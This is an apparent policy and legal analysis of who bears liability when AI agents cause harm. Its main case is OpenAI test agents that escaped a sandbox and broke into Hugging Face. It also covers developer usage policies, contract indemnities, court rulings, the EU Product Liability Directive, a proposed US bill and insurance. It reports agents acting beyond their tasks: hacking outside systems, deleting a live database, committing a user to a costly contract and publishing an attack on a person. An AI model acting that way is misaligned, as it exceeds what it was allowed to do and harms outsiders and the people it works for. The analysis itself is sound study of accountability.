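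Laboratories also give their models to outside testers, which again divides the deployer's role. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI later said other incidents involving Britain's AI Security Institute and Irregular, a company that tests AI models, were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

Suppose a testing firm accidentally leaves its sandbox connected to the internet, and the model it is testing breaks into a shop's website. The firm is the deployer because it built the environment and gave the agent its access, so it should answer first for the mistake. But the laboratory supplied a model with reduced safeguards and probably knew more than the firm about what the model might do. If the model ran on the laboratory's servers, the laboratory could also have monitored it and cut it off.

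A reasonable division would make the testing firm responsible for the set-up and the laboratory responsible for disclosing the model's known habits, inspecting the set-up beforehand and monitoring the run. Whichever discovers the break-in should tell the shop immediately, and they can settle the cost between themselves afterwards. A laboratory that had to pay for every mistake by a tester could decide not to allow outside tests. If the firm had to pay for everything, only the largest firms could be willing to do the work, and the shop might never be paid if a small firm went bankrupt.

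### Was the risk foreseeable?

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents. It did not intend the tasks to be impossible. But it had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and it let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. Two of the three conditions therefore resulted partly from its own choices, even if it did not foresee how the conditions would combine.

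The case for foreseeability grew stronger over time. In early May, OpenAI might fairly have said that nobody had seen agents behave this way. By 27 June its staff had seen it, and by 5 July they knew that someone had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI's decision to restart the tests two days later is the hardest to defend. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others, and OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

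Critics also point to warnings from staff. Five people told Reuters that employees had raised security concerns with OpenAI's executives and board, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați*. Most of the concerns were about people obtaining confidential information, so they are weak evidence that anyone predicted that agents would escape. A more relevant concern was that researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of every change. OpenAI replied that it protects its most sensitive projects separately and regularly checks its tools.

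Antipov reports that OpenAI, in its response to California's lawsuit, also argues that every large developer faces these risks and that the suit singles out one company. This may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it undermines any claim that OpenAI was surprised. If agents have escaped from tests at several laboratories, each laboratory has reason to expect an escape.

Some third parties contributed to their own exposure. Willison recorded that Akshat Bubna, the technical chief of the cloud company Modal, said one of its customers had left a service open to anyone on the internet and an agent had used it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese, Australia's prime minister, wants investigators to find out why government systems missed the Medicare breach. Website owners have a duty to secure their sites, but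 their lapses don't excuse a deployer whose agent takes advantage of them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. That reduces OpenAI's blame, but the attorney general says Hugging Face's security team still spent two weeks repairing the damage.

### What disclosure and outside review are worth

In its defence, OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of its failure. Its technical report includes the June decision not to stop the run, which outsiders might never have discovered. The company was less open about other cases. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress asked whether it knew of similar incidents, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said it had refused to answer.

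OpenAI also let outsiders examine the evidence. Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days on its premises, received more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts, and took no payment beyond free use of its models. They corrected at least one likely misunderstanding, that the agents were mainly trying to get the answers.

The terms of the outside review were restrictive, though. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The scope excluded the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. So the review confirms much of what the agents did, but offers no independent judgement on why OpenAI failed to stop them or whether its changes will work. METR also acknowledges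 that the risk of deterring other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about wording and redaction.

A commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* posted to the forum LessWrong argued that investigators should have the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air crashes. The Decoder reported that METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes and into whether a company's planned remedies would work. Such an investigation could take weeks or months and would expose trade secrets, so companies are unlikely to agree to it every time unless the law requires it.

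In November, OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations access to experimental models, training data, source code and monitoring systems. This goes much further than the July review. But Antipov reports that Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can still withhold material. The first message board appeared in May, during a training run that nobody had singled out as dangerous, so a reviewer limited to periods agreed in advance could easily miss the next one.

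## Usage policies and contracts that assign responsibility to customers

Most AI agents are used by a customer who has usually accepted terms that set out the customer's responsibilities, though no customer was involved when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face. X changed its terms on 9 October 2026, Meta on 30 October and Anthropic on 12 November.

Some clauses in these documents set rules for customers' conduct, such as having a person check a decision before anyone acts on it. Others determine who pays when something goes wrong, even if everyone behaved well. Anthropic's new policy mostly sets rules of conduct, while the new clauses from Meta and X mostly place losses on the customer.

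### What Anthropic requires of its customers

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds everyone who uses Claude, including companies that build products on it and those products' users, whereas OpenAI's 2023 proposal is not binding. For companies that deploy agents, the policy's rules for high-risk uses matter more than its new ban on sustained cruelty towards the model, the ban that gives *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Marks & Clerk, its title.

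Those rules cover advice and decisions about individuals in 11 areas, including medicine, credit, housing, employment and public benefits. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the model's recommendation before anyone relies or acts on it. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field, a licence if the law requires one, and the authority to change the result. The reviewer remains responsible for that result. The customer must tell the affected person that AI was involved, but doesn't have to name Claude.

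Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reported that the 2025 policy's high-risk rules applied only to consumer-facing outputs. They apparently did not cover a landlord who used Claude internally to rank rental applications. Now such a landlord needs a qualified reviewer and must tell applicants about the AI.

Anthropic waives its human review requirement, where the law permits, for some decisions that wholly favour the individual. For example, an insurer's agent can pay a claim in full without review, but a person must check a reduced payment. This distinction is sensible because a mistaken refusal harms the claimant, whereas the insurer bears the cost of a mistaken payment and can set its own limits.

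Anthropic leaves less to judgement when hardware that could injure someone, such as a vehicle, a press or a drug pump, acts on Claude's output without human approval. Its rules require that a qualified person be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if that person intervenes or if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. Any limits on speed, force or dose must come from the equipment itself or from a controller that doesn't depend on the model.

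If a warehouse robot's controller caps its speed at half a metre per second near people, the robot stays within that limit even if the model misreads the scene and commands three metres per second, and nobody notices the error.

The rule on advice and decisions has no such safeguard. It depends on a reviewer noticing what is wrong, which most of Anthropic's testers of Claude Code failed to do. Anthropic doesn't say how long a meaningful review takes or how a customer should check that its reviewers catch errors. A hospital could give a licensed nurse 300 recommendations to approve in an eight-hour shift, about 96 seconds each with no breaks, and it would be hard to prove that the hospital had broken the rule.

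### What the policy leaves open for agents

Anthropic's usage policy also has a short clause that makes users responsible for ensuring that the agents they build or deploy comply with the policy, including in what those agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. Anthropic's help page *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, which predates the new version of the policy, gives examples of banned conduct, including making unauthorised payments and using another person's stored credentials to access their account without permission.

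The clause adds no safeguards like those for machinery. The high-risk rules also exclude business operations that don't advise on or decide about a specific individual. A company can therefore let Claude delete a live database without an approval step and still comply with these rules. The PocketOS deletion would have fallen outside them, even though it left people at rental counters without bookings.

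Anthropic could extend the machinery rule to software by requiring something outside the model to enforce limits on deletions and payments. It already advises developers to take such precautions. Deciding where the rule should apply would be difficult, because agents constantly delete temporary files and Anthropic can't see which deletions matter. A rule covering only payments to outsiders and the deletion of live customer records would avoid most of that problem.

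Anthropic's policy goes further than the courts have so far by banning conduct that circumvents "the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". A shopping agent that ran on Claude and hid its identity from Amazon would probably break this rule.

Anthropic can warn customers, slow their access, or suspend or terminate it. These penalties are a serious threat to a company whose product depends on Claude, but a weak one to someone like MJ Rathbun's operator, who switched between several companies' models. Marks & Clerk warn that a company with a public chatbot may be held responsible for its users' behaviour, and question how Anthropic will enforce the rules in practice. Anthropic, which writes the rules, can also agree different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate.

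### Who pays under the contracts

Meta's Commercial Terms cover business use of its products, from advertising to WhatsApp Business accounts. According to National Law Review, the terms make customers "solely responsible" for the risks of AI features and for their output. Meta treats continued use as acceptance, and a business that disagrees has to stop using the products commercially. If a shop's WhatsApp agent misstates its refund policy, the shop may face the buyer's claim, and under Meta's separate Business AI Terms it may also have to pay for Meta's defence.

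X's January terms, archived by ConductAtlas, made users responsible for their prompts and the resulting outputs. X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) extends that responsibility to "features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf", although X builds these features and decides what they can do.

OpenAI made a similar change at about the same time, adding a clause on "dots", its autonomous agents. ConductAtlas dates the clause to 30 September. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users are responsible for what dots do on their behalf and must supervise them in proportion to the possible consequences. Users must also monitor their accounts and promptly report payment errors to their bank or payment provider. The shop that receives an agent's order may also disclaim the loss. Instacart, a grocery delivery service, tells customers that they connect outside automated systems at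 their own risk, according to terms quoted by ConductAtlas. If an agent orders the wrong quantity, both companies' terms assign responsibility to the shopper.

These contracts assign responsibility mainly through indemnities and liability caps. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's legal costs and damages if an outsider sues that party. A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. The table compares the companies' terms.

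| Terms | Customer's responsibility | Claims the customer must cover | Limit on the company's own liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | Judge whether outputs suit the use and need human review | Claims over its inputs, or over use that breaks Anthropic's rules | Fees for the past 12 months; lost data and profits excluded |
| Anthropic, individuals | All actions Claude takes for the user | Claims over any use of the service | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
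| OpenAI, business (May 2025) | All use of outputs | Claims over its applications or content, or over use that breaks the contract | Payments for the past 12 months, with exceptions such as gross negligence |
| Meta, business AI | All risks of AI features | Claims arising from its use of Meta's business agents | Lost profits and other indirect losses excluded |

Model developers give much narrower indemnities in return. Anthropic, in its *Commercial Terms of Service*, and OpenAI, in its business contract, promise to defend customers against claims that the service infringes someone's intellectual property, with several exceptions. The developer may therefore pay if an agent copies a protected passage into a report, but it has made no such promise if the agent deletes a stranger's records. Google's general terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, also require business users to indemnify Google over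 their content and use of its services.

The caps are low compared with the damage an agent can do. A company that pays Anthropic $2,000 a month could recover at most $24,000, and probably much less after losing a database, because the contract excludes lost data even when the loss was foreseeable. For beta services, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit the company's liability to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less. An individual who pays $20 a month could recover up to $120. Anthropic's and OpenAI's business contracts also cap the customer's liability, but not for indemnities, so there is no limit on what a customer might owe if it has to defend the developer.

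Anthropic's business contract also gives customers a financial reason to follow Anthropic's rules, because those that do have a good chance of avoiding the indemnity. OpenAI's business contract requires customers to cover any third-party claim related to their applications, however carefully they built them. This difference in incentives may be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic's indemnity also covers claims related to the customer's inputs. When an agent reads a web page, the customer's program submits that page as an input, so Anthropic could argue that the customer must cover a claim caused by a prompt injection.

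Individuals are the least able to judge an agent, yet they accept the broadest obligations. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) warn that Claude's actions may not "operate as you intended", make the user responsible for all of them, and require the user to indemnify Anthropic for any use of the service. A business doesn't have to indemnify Anthropic if it breaks no rules and supplies harmless inputs. Some of the consumer terms are unenforceable under consumer law in some places.

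### Whether the losses fall in the right place

Lawyers and economists often argue that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to prevent the next one. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider".

Suppose 10,000 shops use the same WhatsApp agent, and a flaw in the model makes it occasionally misstate refund policies that the shops entered correctly. The flaw costs each shop an average of $50 a month. A shop could catch the errors by checking every conversation, but that would cost $200 a month, so none does. The model developer could find and fix the flaw for $100,000, which is about six days of the shops' combined losses of $500,000 a month. But if the contract places every loss on the shops, the developer saves nothing in damages by fixing it.

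These figures are invented to illustrate a real problem. National Law Review points out that Meta builds and controls the model, while the customer who carries the risk knows the least about how it behaves. Competition normally gives a developer a reason to fix errors that customers can see, but shops that don't know about the flaw won't leave because of it.

Developers can reasonably answer that only the customer knows what is at stake. One customer may use an agent to write menus and another to close bank accounts, and both may pay the same fee. If the developer had to cover every loss in full, it would either charge the menu writer for the bank's risk or refuse the bank's business. The bank can also buy insurance against a risk it understands. This is a good argument for some kind of cap on liability, but a weaker one for excluding liability for lost data altogether or for attributing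 a customer's whole loss to its own choices.

A developer's disclosures also affect who can most easily prevent a loss. A customer that has read the error rates Anthropic published for Claude Code's classifier can easily keep the agent away from its live database, but customers can't plan for a weakness they were never told about. It would therefore be reasonable for developers to bear at least part of the losses from serious faults that they knew about and didn't disclose. OpenAI's exception for gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness, might cover the worst of these cases. Anthropic's business contract has no such exception, though its limits apply only as far as the law allows.

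The result is different when the customer wrongly grants a credential. PocketOS could have moved its token out of the agent's reach in minutes. Anthropic could not have known the token was there, and Anysphere would have found it hard to tell a dangerous token from a harmless one. Anysphere could have blocked unapproved network requests, but that would have inconvenienced every customer to guard against one customer's mistake. A contract that makes the customer bear the loss from the exposed token therefore assigns responsibility correctly.

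But the token was only part of the cause. Railway later took less than a week to add a deletion delay, which was far cheaper than asking every customer to audit its credentials. Railway could therefore probably have prevented the data loss at the lowest cost, even though PocketOS could have prevented the agent's access at the lowest cost.

A clause that makes the customer responsible for everything an agent does works well for the exposed token but badly for the refund error, because it ignores what caused the loss. It is simple, though. Under a rule based on causes, the shop and the model developer would argue over whether the model was faulty or the shop's instructions were vague, and the argument could cost more than the refunds. They could settle some of these disputes with logs, but the developer often holds evidence about the model that the shop can't get.

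An efficient division of responsibility can also be unfair. A multinational can negotiate its contract and hire people to test an agent before accepting the risk, but a café that depends on its WhatsApp account has little choice but to accept Meta's terms. Its continued use of the account is poor evidence that it agreed to bear the losses.

### What the contracts can't settle

A contract divides losses only between the parties that agreed to it. Scott Shambaugh had no agreement with MJ Rathbun's operator about what the agent could publish, so the operator's terms with a model provider couldn't reduce any claim he had against the operator or the provider. The same is true of a car renter whose booking disappears because of another company's agent.

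If an outsider sues a model developer and wins, the developer must pay and can then use the indemnity to recover the money from its customer, but only if the customer has it. A developer that owes $1 million and holds an indemnity from a firm with $50,000 in assets must still bear at least $950,000 itself. Even a one-sided contract therefore leaves the developer with some reason to care what its customers' agents can do, if the law lets outsiders sue it.

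The usage policy also gives little direct help to an outsider who is harmed. Anyone can report harmful outputs to Anthropic, which might then suspend the customer, but suspension doesn't compensate the outsider. Many people wouldn't know to report to Anthropic, because a customer that discloses its use of AI doesn't have to say whose model it uses. To recover a loss, the outsider would need a claim under the general law against the customer, the developer or both.

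## Courts and legislators: who pays when an agent causes harm

### A chatbot's wrong answer

The best-known ruling on whether a company is responsible for its AI system involved the chatbot on Air Canada's website. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference, so Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

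Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024, took this to mean the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also saw no reason why a customer should trust one page of the site over another. He found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

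The law firm Dickinson Wright, in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), expects American courts to reach the same result. The answer to Air Canada's main argument applies equally to agents, because an agent is no more a separate legal entity than a chatbot is. The rest of the ruling is harder to apply to agents. Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a careless false statement and a person who reasonably relied on it. If an airline's agent cancelled the wrong passenger's ticket, that passenger would not have relied on anything the agent wrote and would have to sue for breach of contract. A stranger like Scott Shambaugh, whom MJ Rathbun attacked, has no contract either. Rivers also didn't have to divide the loss between the airline and whoever supplied its chatbot, and his decisions don't bind other courts.

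California has put part of the same reasoning into law. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue that the system did so autonomously. As Yao notes, the law doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between user and developer. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it, or share the fault with someone else. In a California suit over the PocketOS deletion, Anysphere couldn't argue that the agent had acted on its own, but it could point out that PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file.

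### What the older law offers

No U.S. federal statute specifically covers liability for AI agents, so a person harmed by one has to bring a more general kind of claim.

Judges can start by treating an AI agent as a tool of whoever uses it. Dickinson Wright finds this position in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American case law that judges often follow. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee had abandoned the job to pursue personal aims, but someone who uses a tool cannot make that defense. On this view, MJ Rathbun's operator published the attack on Shambaugh. Shambaugh would still have to find the operator and prove defamation.

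The software's supplier can also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, whose software screens applicants, had discriminated against him as the employers' agent, a legal term that here refers to the company and not its software.

Contract law can bind people to deals their software makes. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human reviewed it. Yao retells a New York Times report in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. When he said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

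Under the American rule, the sponsorship might well have bound him. The Act lets individuals undo some of their own mistakes when they deal with another party's program, but it has no similar rule for mistakes made by their own program. Heyneman would have had to rely on ordinary contract law, for instance by arguing that the other side must have known the agent had no authority to spend that much.

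People who have no contract with the developer can sue for negligence. Aaron Rieke, a former official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told a congressional panel in October that such a claim generally needs a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a recognised injury and a causal link between the failure and the injury (Keith, 2026, *Panel*). If OpenAI's agents had damaged the chemistry teacher's wiki, for example, the dispute would be over whether OpenAI should have foreseen the damage. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said building such a case could be hard when a model misbehaves in a new way (The New York Times, republished by The Indian Express).

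Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, answer that a defendant only has to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens. They cite cases including *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, decided by Britain's House of Lords in 1963. Workmen had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy was badly burned when a lamp fell in and exploded. The boy won because a burn was foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. By the same logic, a developer need only have foreseen that agents under test might reach other people's computers, not that they would build a message board. Calo's difficulty therefore matters most for the earliest incidents and shrinks each time a laboratory publishes another.

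The type of injury may be the bigger obstacle to a negligence claim, because American courts are often unwilling to award damages for purely financial losses that one stranger causes another. A traveller who lost a car booking because of the PocketOS deletion would probably have no negligence claim against Anysphere, and would have to pursue the rental firm under their contract.

Product liability depends mainly on whether the product was defective. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her son's suicide, and a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims go ahead. The judge also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. Companies that deploy agents will probably find the speech defence even harder to use, because deleting a file or placing an order isn't much like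 speaking. A claimant could argue that an agent's design was defective if it let the agent delete live data without a delay. Railway's quick repair after the PocketOS incident shows that a safer design sometimes takes little time to build.

Consumer protection law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC and state attorneys general enforce it. If a company advertises that its shopping agent always asks before buying, but its own tests show that the agent fails to ask one time in 14, a regulator could act against the advertisement before the agent has bought anything. This route is less useful to someone who has already lost money. The FTC can usually order a company to change its conduct, but in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of recovering victims' money.

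### When nobody intended the break-in

Computer-crime law is a poor fit for the attack on Hugging Face. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Amazon used against Perplexity, applies to people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation. A person who tells an agent to break into a bank clearly meets that requirement, but OpenAI's staff told agents to pass a hacking test and learned about the intrusion only after it was over.

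If the person using an agent is the one who enters the computer, as the Ninth Circuit reasoned in the Perplexity case, then OpenAI entered Hugging Face's servers, because it was the user of the agents as well as their maker. That doesn't establish that OpenAI did so intentionally. Some of the agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and if employees had written that, a court could have attributed their knowledge to the company. But the instrument theory treats an agent as a tool, which has no knowledge to attribute. The theory therefore prevents a victim from using the agent's reasoning as proof of the company's intent, even though it also prevents the company from blaming its agent.

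Prosecutors could look instead at what OpenAI's staff knew. The warnings they received before the company restarted its tests in July are good evidence of carelessness, and perhaps of recklessness, but they don't show that anyone meant to enter Hugging Face's systems. Calo describes the result as "victims without perpetrators". This gap in liability is much wider in criminal law than in civil law, where Hugging Face could still sue for negligence.

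### The cases against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026 over a breach of Hugging Face's systems. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law, but that law lets the owner of the damaged computer sue, and LASST doesn't own Hugging Face's computers. The group therefore argues that the hacking was also an unlawful business practice under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets it sue only if it lost money or property itself. LASST says it diverted staff and resources to deal with the incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*.

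This argument is stronger than it sounds, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar one in 2023 from a doctors' association fighting an insurer's policy. But the anti-hacking law also requires a knowing act, so intent is again a problem. LASST wants a court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to change how the company develops AI, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (The Pulse of NH, *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*). Dickinson Wright described OpenAI as still fighting the suit in November.

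Florida's case was originally about ChatGPT. In its *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, of selling a product that encourages self-harm and violence while assuring users that it was safe. On 28 September, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction and cited the agents' break-ins, as Sutton (2026) reported in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*. The order would stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by an outside party, and from advertising ChatGPT as safe or reliable.

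The break-ins help Florida argue that OpenAI overstated its control over its models. They give less support to a complaint about harm to consumers, because no Floridian had bought or used the research model that did most of the damage. *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, the Wall Street Journal's October account in Hindustan Times, describes the request but mentions no ruling.

The FTC's inquiry became public on 30 September. The New York Times reported that it concerns possible liability for harm to consumers. The FTC can close an inquiry without bringing a case.

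California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the broadest suit over the agents on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other people's systems. He also calls the testing a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. In the complaint, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026), noting that OpenAI had itself warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The nuisance claim could avoid much of the difficulty over intent, because Bonta bases it on unsafe testing whose potential harm outweighs its social value, not on a plan to hack anyone.

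*California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that Bonta seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents he cites as one violation by each of the two named companies, the penalties would total $400,000, less than OpenAI was spending per day to review its old agent runs. Counting each misled customer as a violation would produce a far larger total. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices, which could cost it more than the penalties.

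Other suits overlap only partly with these. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI with claims that resemble those in an earlier case against Meta over teenagers and social media (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026)). On 12 November, four nonprofits sued five developers, including Anthropic and Google, to stop them from developing systems that the nonprofits say spread bioweapons and cyberattacks (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026)).

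None of these cases has produced a reported ruling on whether OpenAI is liable for what its agents did. Even if all the claimants won, Hugging Face might receive nothing. It isn't a party to LASST's suit, and restitution under the Unfair Competition Law returns money that a company took from people, but OpenAI didn't take money from Hugging Face. Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own suit against OpenAI or reach a settlement to recover the cost of its two weeks of repairs.

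### Strict liability in Europe, a hacking bill in Washington

The European Union has chosen strict liability, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, gives member states until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive covers products placed on the market after that date and expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud.

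A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable use and, as Blycha and colleagues point out, the product's ability to keep learning after its sale. They can order the producer to hand over evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses, which helps people who could never examine a model themselves. If a faulty model makes an agent defective, the model developer can be liable alongside the company that built the agent.

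Producers can't escape these duties by contract. A liability cap, such as one that might limit a Claude subscriber's recovery to $120, would not apply to a valid claim under the directive.

The directive is strict, but only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It excludes data used for professional purposes and purely financial losses. If an agent pays the wrong person 5,000 euros, the customer can't use the directive to recover the money. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over AI under ordinary fault-based rules, but abandoned it in 2025.

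US Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Chris Murphy (D-Connecticut) announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk, it would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to build reasonable safeguards against hacking when they knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack.

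The bill would change the legal question from whether someone meant to enter the computer to whether the operator knowingly ran the agent, which is nearly always easy to prove. The word "recklessly" is harder to apply. Software can't be reckless in the legal sense, so judges would probably have to ask what the operator ignored. Hawley said that users would answer for reckless deployment and companies for reckless design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

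| | EU Product Liability Directive | AI Agent Accountability Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Producers, including makers of software and of faulty components | Operators and developers of agents |
| What must be proved | A defect, damage and a causal link | Operators: they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers: they omitted reasonable safeguards despite knowing, or having reason to know, that the agent could hack |
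| Harm covered | Injury, damage to property and loss of data, for individuals only | Damage or loss from hacking |
| Criminal penalties | No | Yes |
| Government's role | Courts decide individuals' claims | Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop an operator or developer |

The attack on Hugging Face shows how little the two overlap. A claim under the directive would fail because Hugging Face is a company and its data was professional. It would also fail because OpenAI was testing the agents internally and had not put the research model on the market, so better evidence of a defect would make no difference.

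The American bill fits the incident well. OpenAI was both operator and developer. It knowingly ran the agents, and it could hardly deny knowing they had some ability to hack, since it was measuring that ability. The argument would be about its safeguards. OpenAI could cite its sandboxes, while a prosecutor could cite the classifiers it switched off and its decision to restart the tests in July. But even if Congress passed the bill, prosecutors couldn't apply its criminal provisions to conduct from July 2026, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive punishment.

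A different accident would have the opposite result. If a parent in Lyon asked an agent to tidy the home computer and it permanently deleted ten years of family photographs, French law under the directive could make the agent's producer pay to recover them, although the parent could claim little if a free backup existed. The Hawley and Murphy bill would not help, because the parent had allowed the agent onto the computer and nobody hacked anything.

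### The "reasonable agent" standard

Neither law spells out what a careful developer should do. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard of care, which a judge could apply under ordinary tort law. Under this standard, an agent should describe any high-risk action and get a person's agreement before taking it. It should show its sources and its uncertainty when someone may rely on its advice. During long tasks, it should check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal. The standard also requires whoever controls the logging to keep records that would reveal any tampering.

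The log would also help a court divide the blame. Yao would have the court ask whether the step that did the harm was a means to the goal the user set. If so, the user would generally not be liable, just as someone who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. The injured person can sue a contractor but not a program, so liability would tend to fall on the developer or deployer who gave the agent its powers. If the agent had abandoned the user's goal altogether, the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

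On this view, the Davos sponsorship was a means to a goal that Heyneman had set. If the agent could agree to payments without a spending limit or a confirmation, Yao would place most of the responsibility on its makers. Heyneman would share it if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to sign contracts. The organisers could still try to hold him to the deal. If they succeeded, he would have to try to recover the money from the developer, whose terms probably limit what it owes him.

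Yao's approach conflicts with the instrument theory, under which the user is responsible for whatever the tool does. Yao's approach is fairer to ordinary users, who can't know which method an agent will choose. But a company could benefit from giving its agent vague instructions, because the less a user specifies, the more of the agent's conduct counts as a method that someone else chose. Courts could limit this by expecting more precise instructions from businesses than from consumers.

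The standard is practical to apply because a judge can check whether an agent had a confirmation step or a log without understanding how the model works. If the records are missing or look selective, the court can hold that against the party that controlled them, which gives developers a reason to keep good records. But a confirmation step may do very little, as Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code showed. Yao accepts that people may get used to such prompts and that nobody has yet tested the standard against real cases. A court should therefore ask for evidence that a developer's safeguards work, and treat a prompt that most users click through as a weak safeguard.

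### Compulsory insurance

A ruling that someone must pay is worth little if that person has no money, as could easily happen with a hobbyist who runs an agent at home. Lawmakers could require insurance, as they do for drivers.

Keith's panel discussed a nuclear precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of an American nuclear plant must buy a fixed amount of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all the reactor owners contribute to a shared fund, now roughly $16 billion. In return, the law caps their liability. A similar law for AI might require each large laboratory to buy insurance and to contribute after a catastrophe at any of them, which would also give the laboratories a reason to watch one another's safety.

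Insurers would find it difficult to price coverage for agents. The panellists noted that the technology changes quickly, so past claims are a poor guide, and that different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. An insurer covering 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year, expects to pay about $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it would have to pay more than $20 million only about once in 600 years. But if all the companies run the same model and a single flaw causes every loss, the insurer would owe nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average annual cost is still $10 million, but the $1 billion loss would bankrupt an insurer with $20 million in reserve.

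Ordinary policies for smaller risks are already on sale. Yao cites one that the insurer HSB introduced for small businesses in March 2026. Insurers could charge less to a deployer that keeps good logs and limits its agents' spending, which would reward precautions before any accident. If premiums stayed the same whatever precautions a company took, insurance could instead make it less careful.

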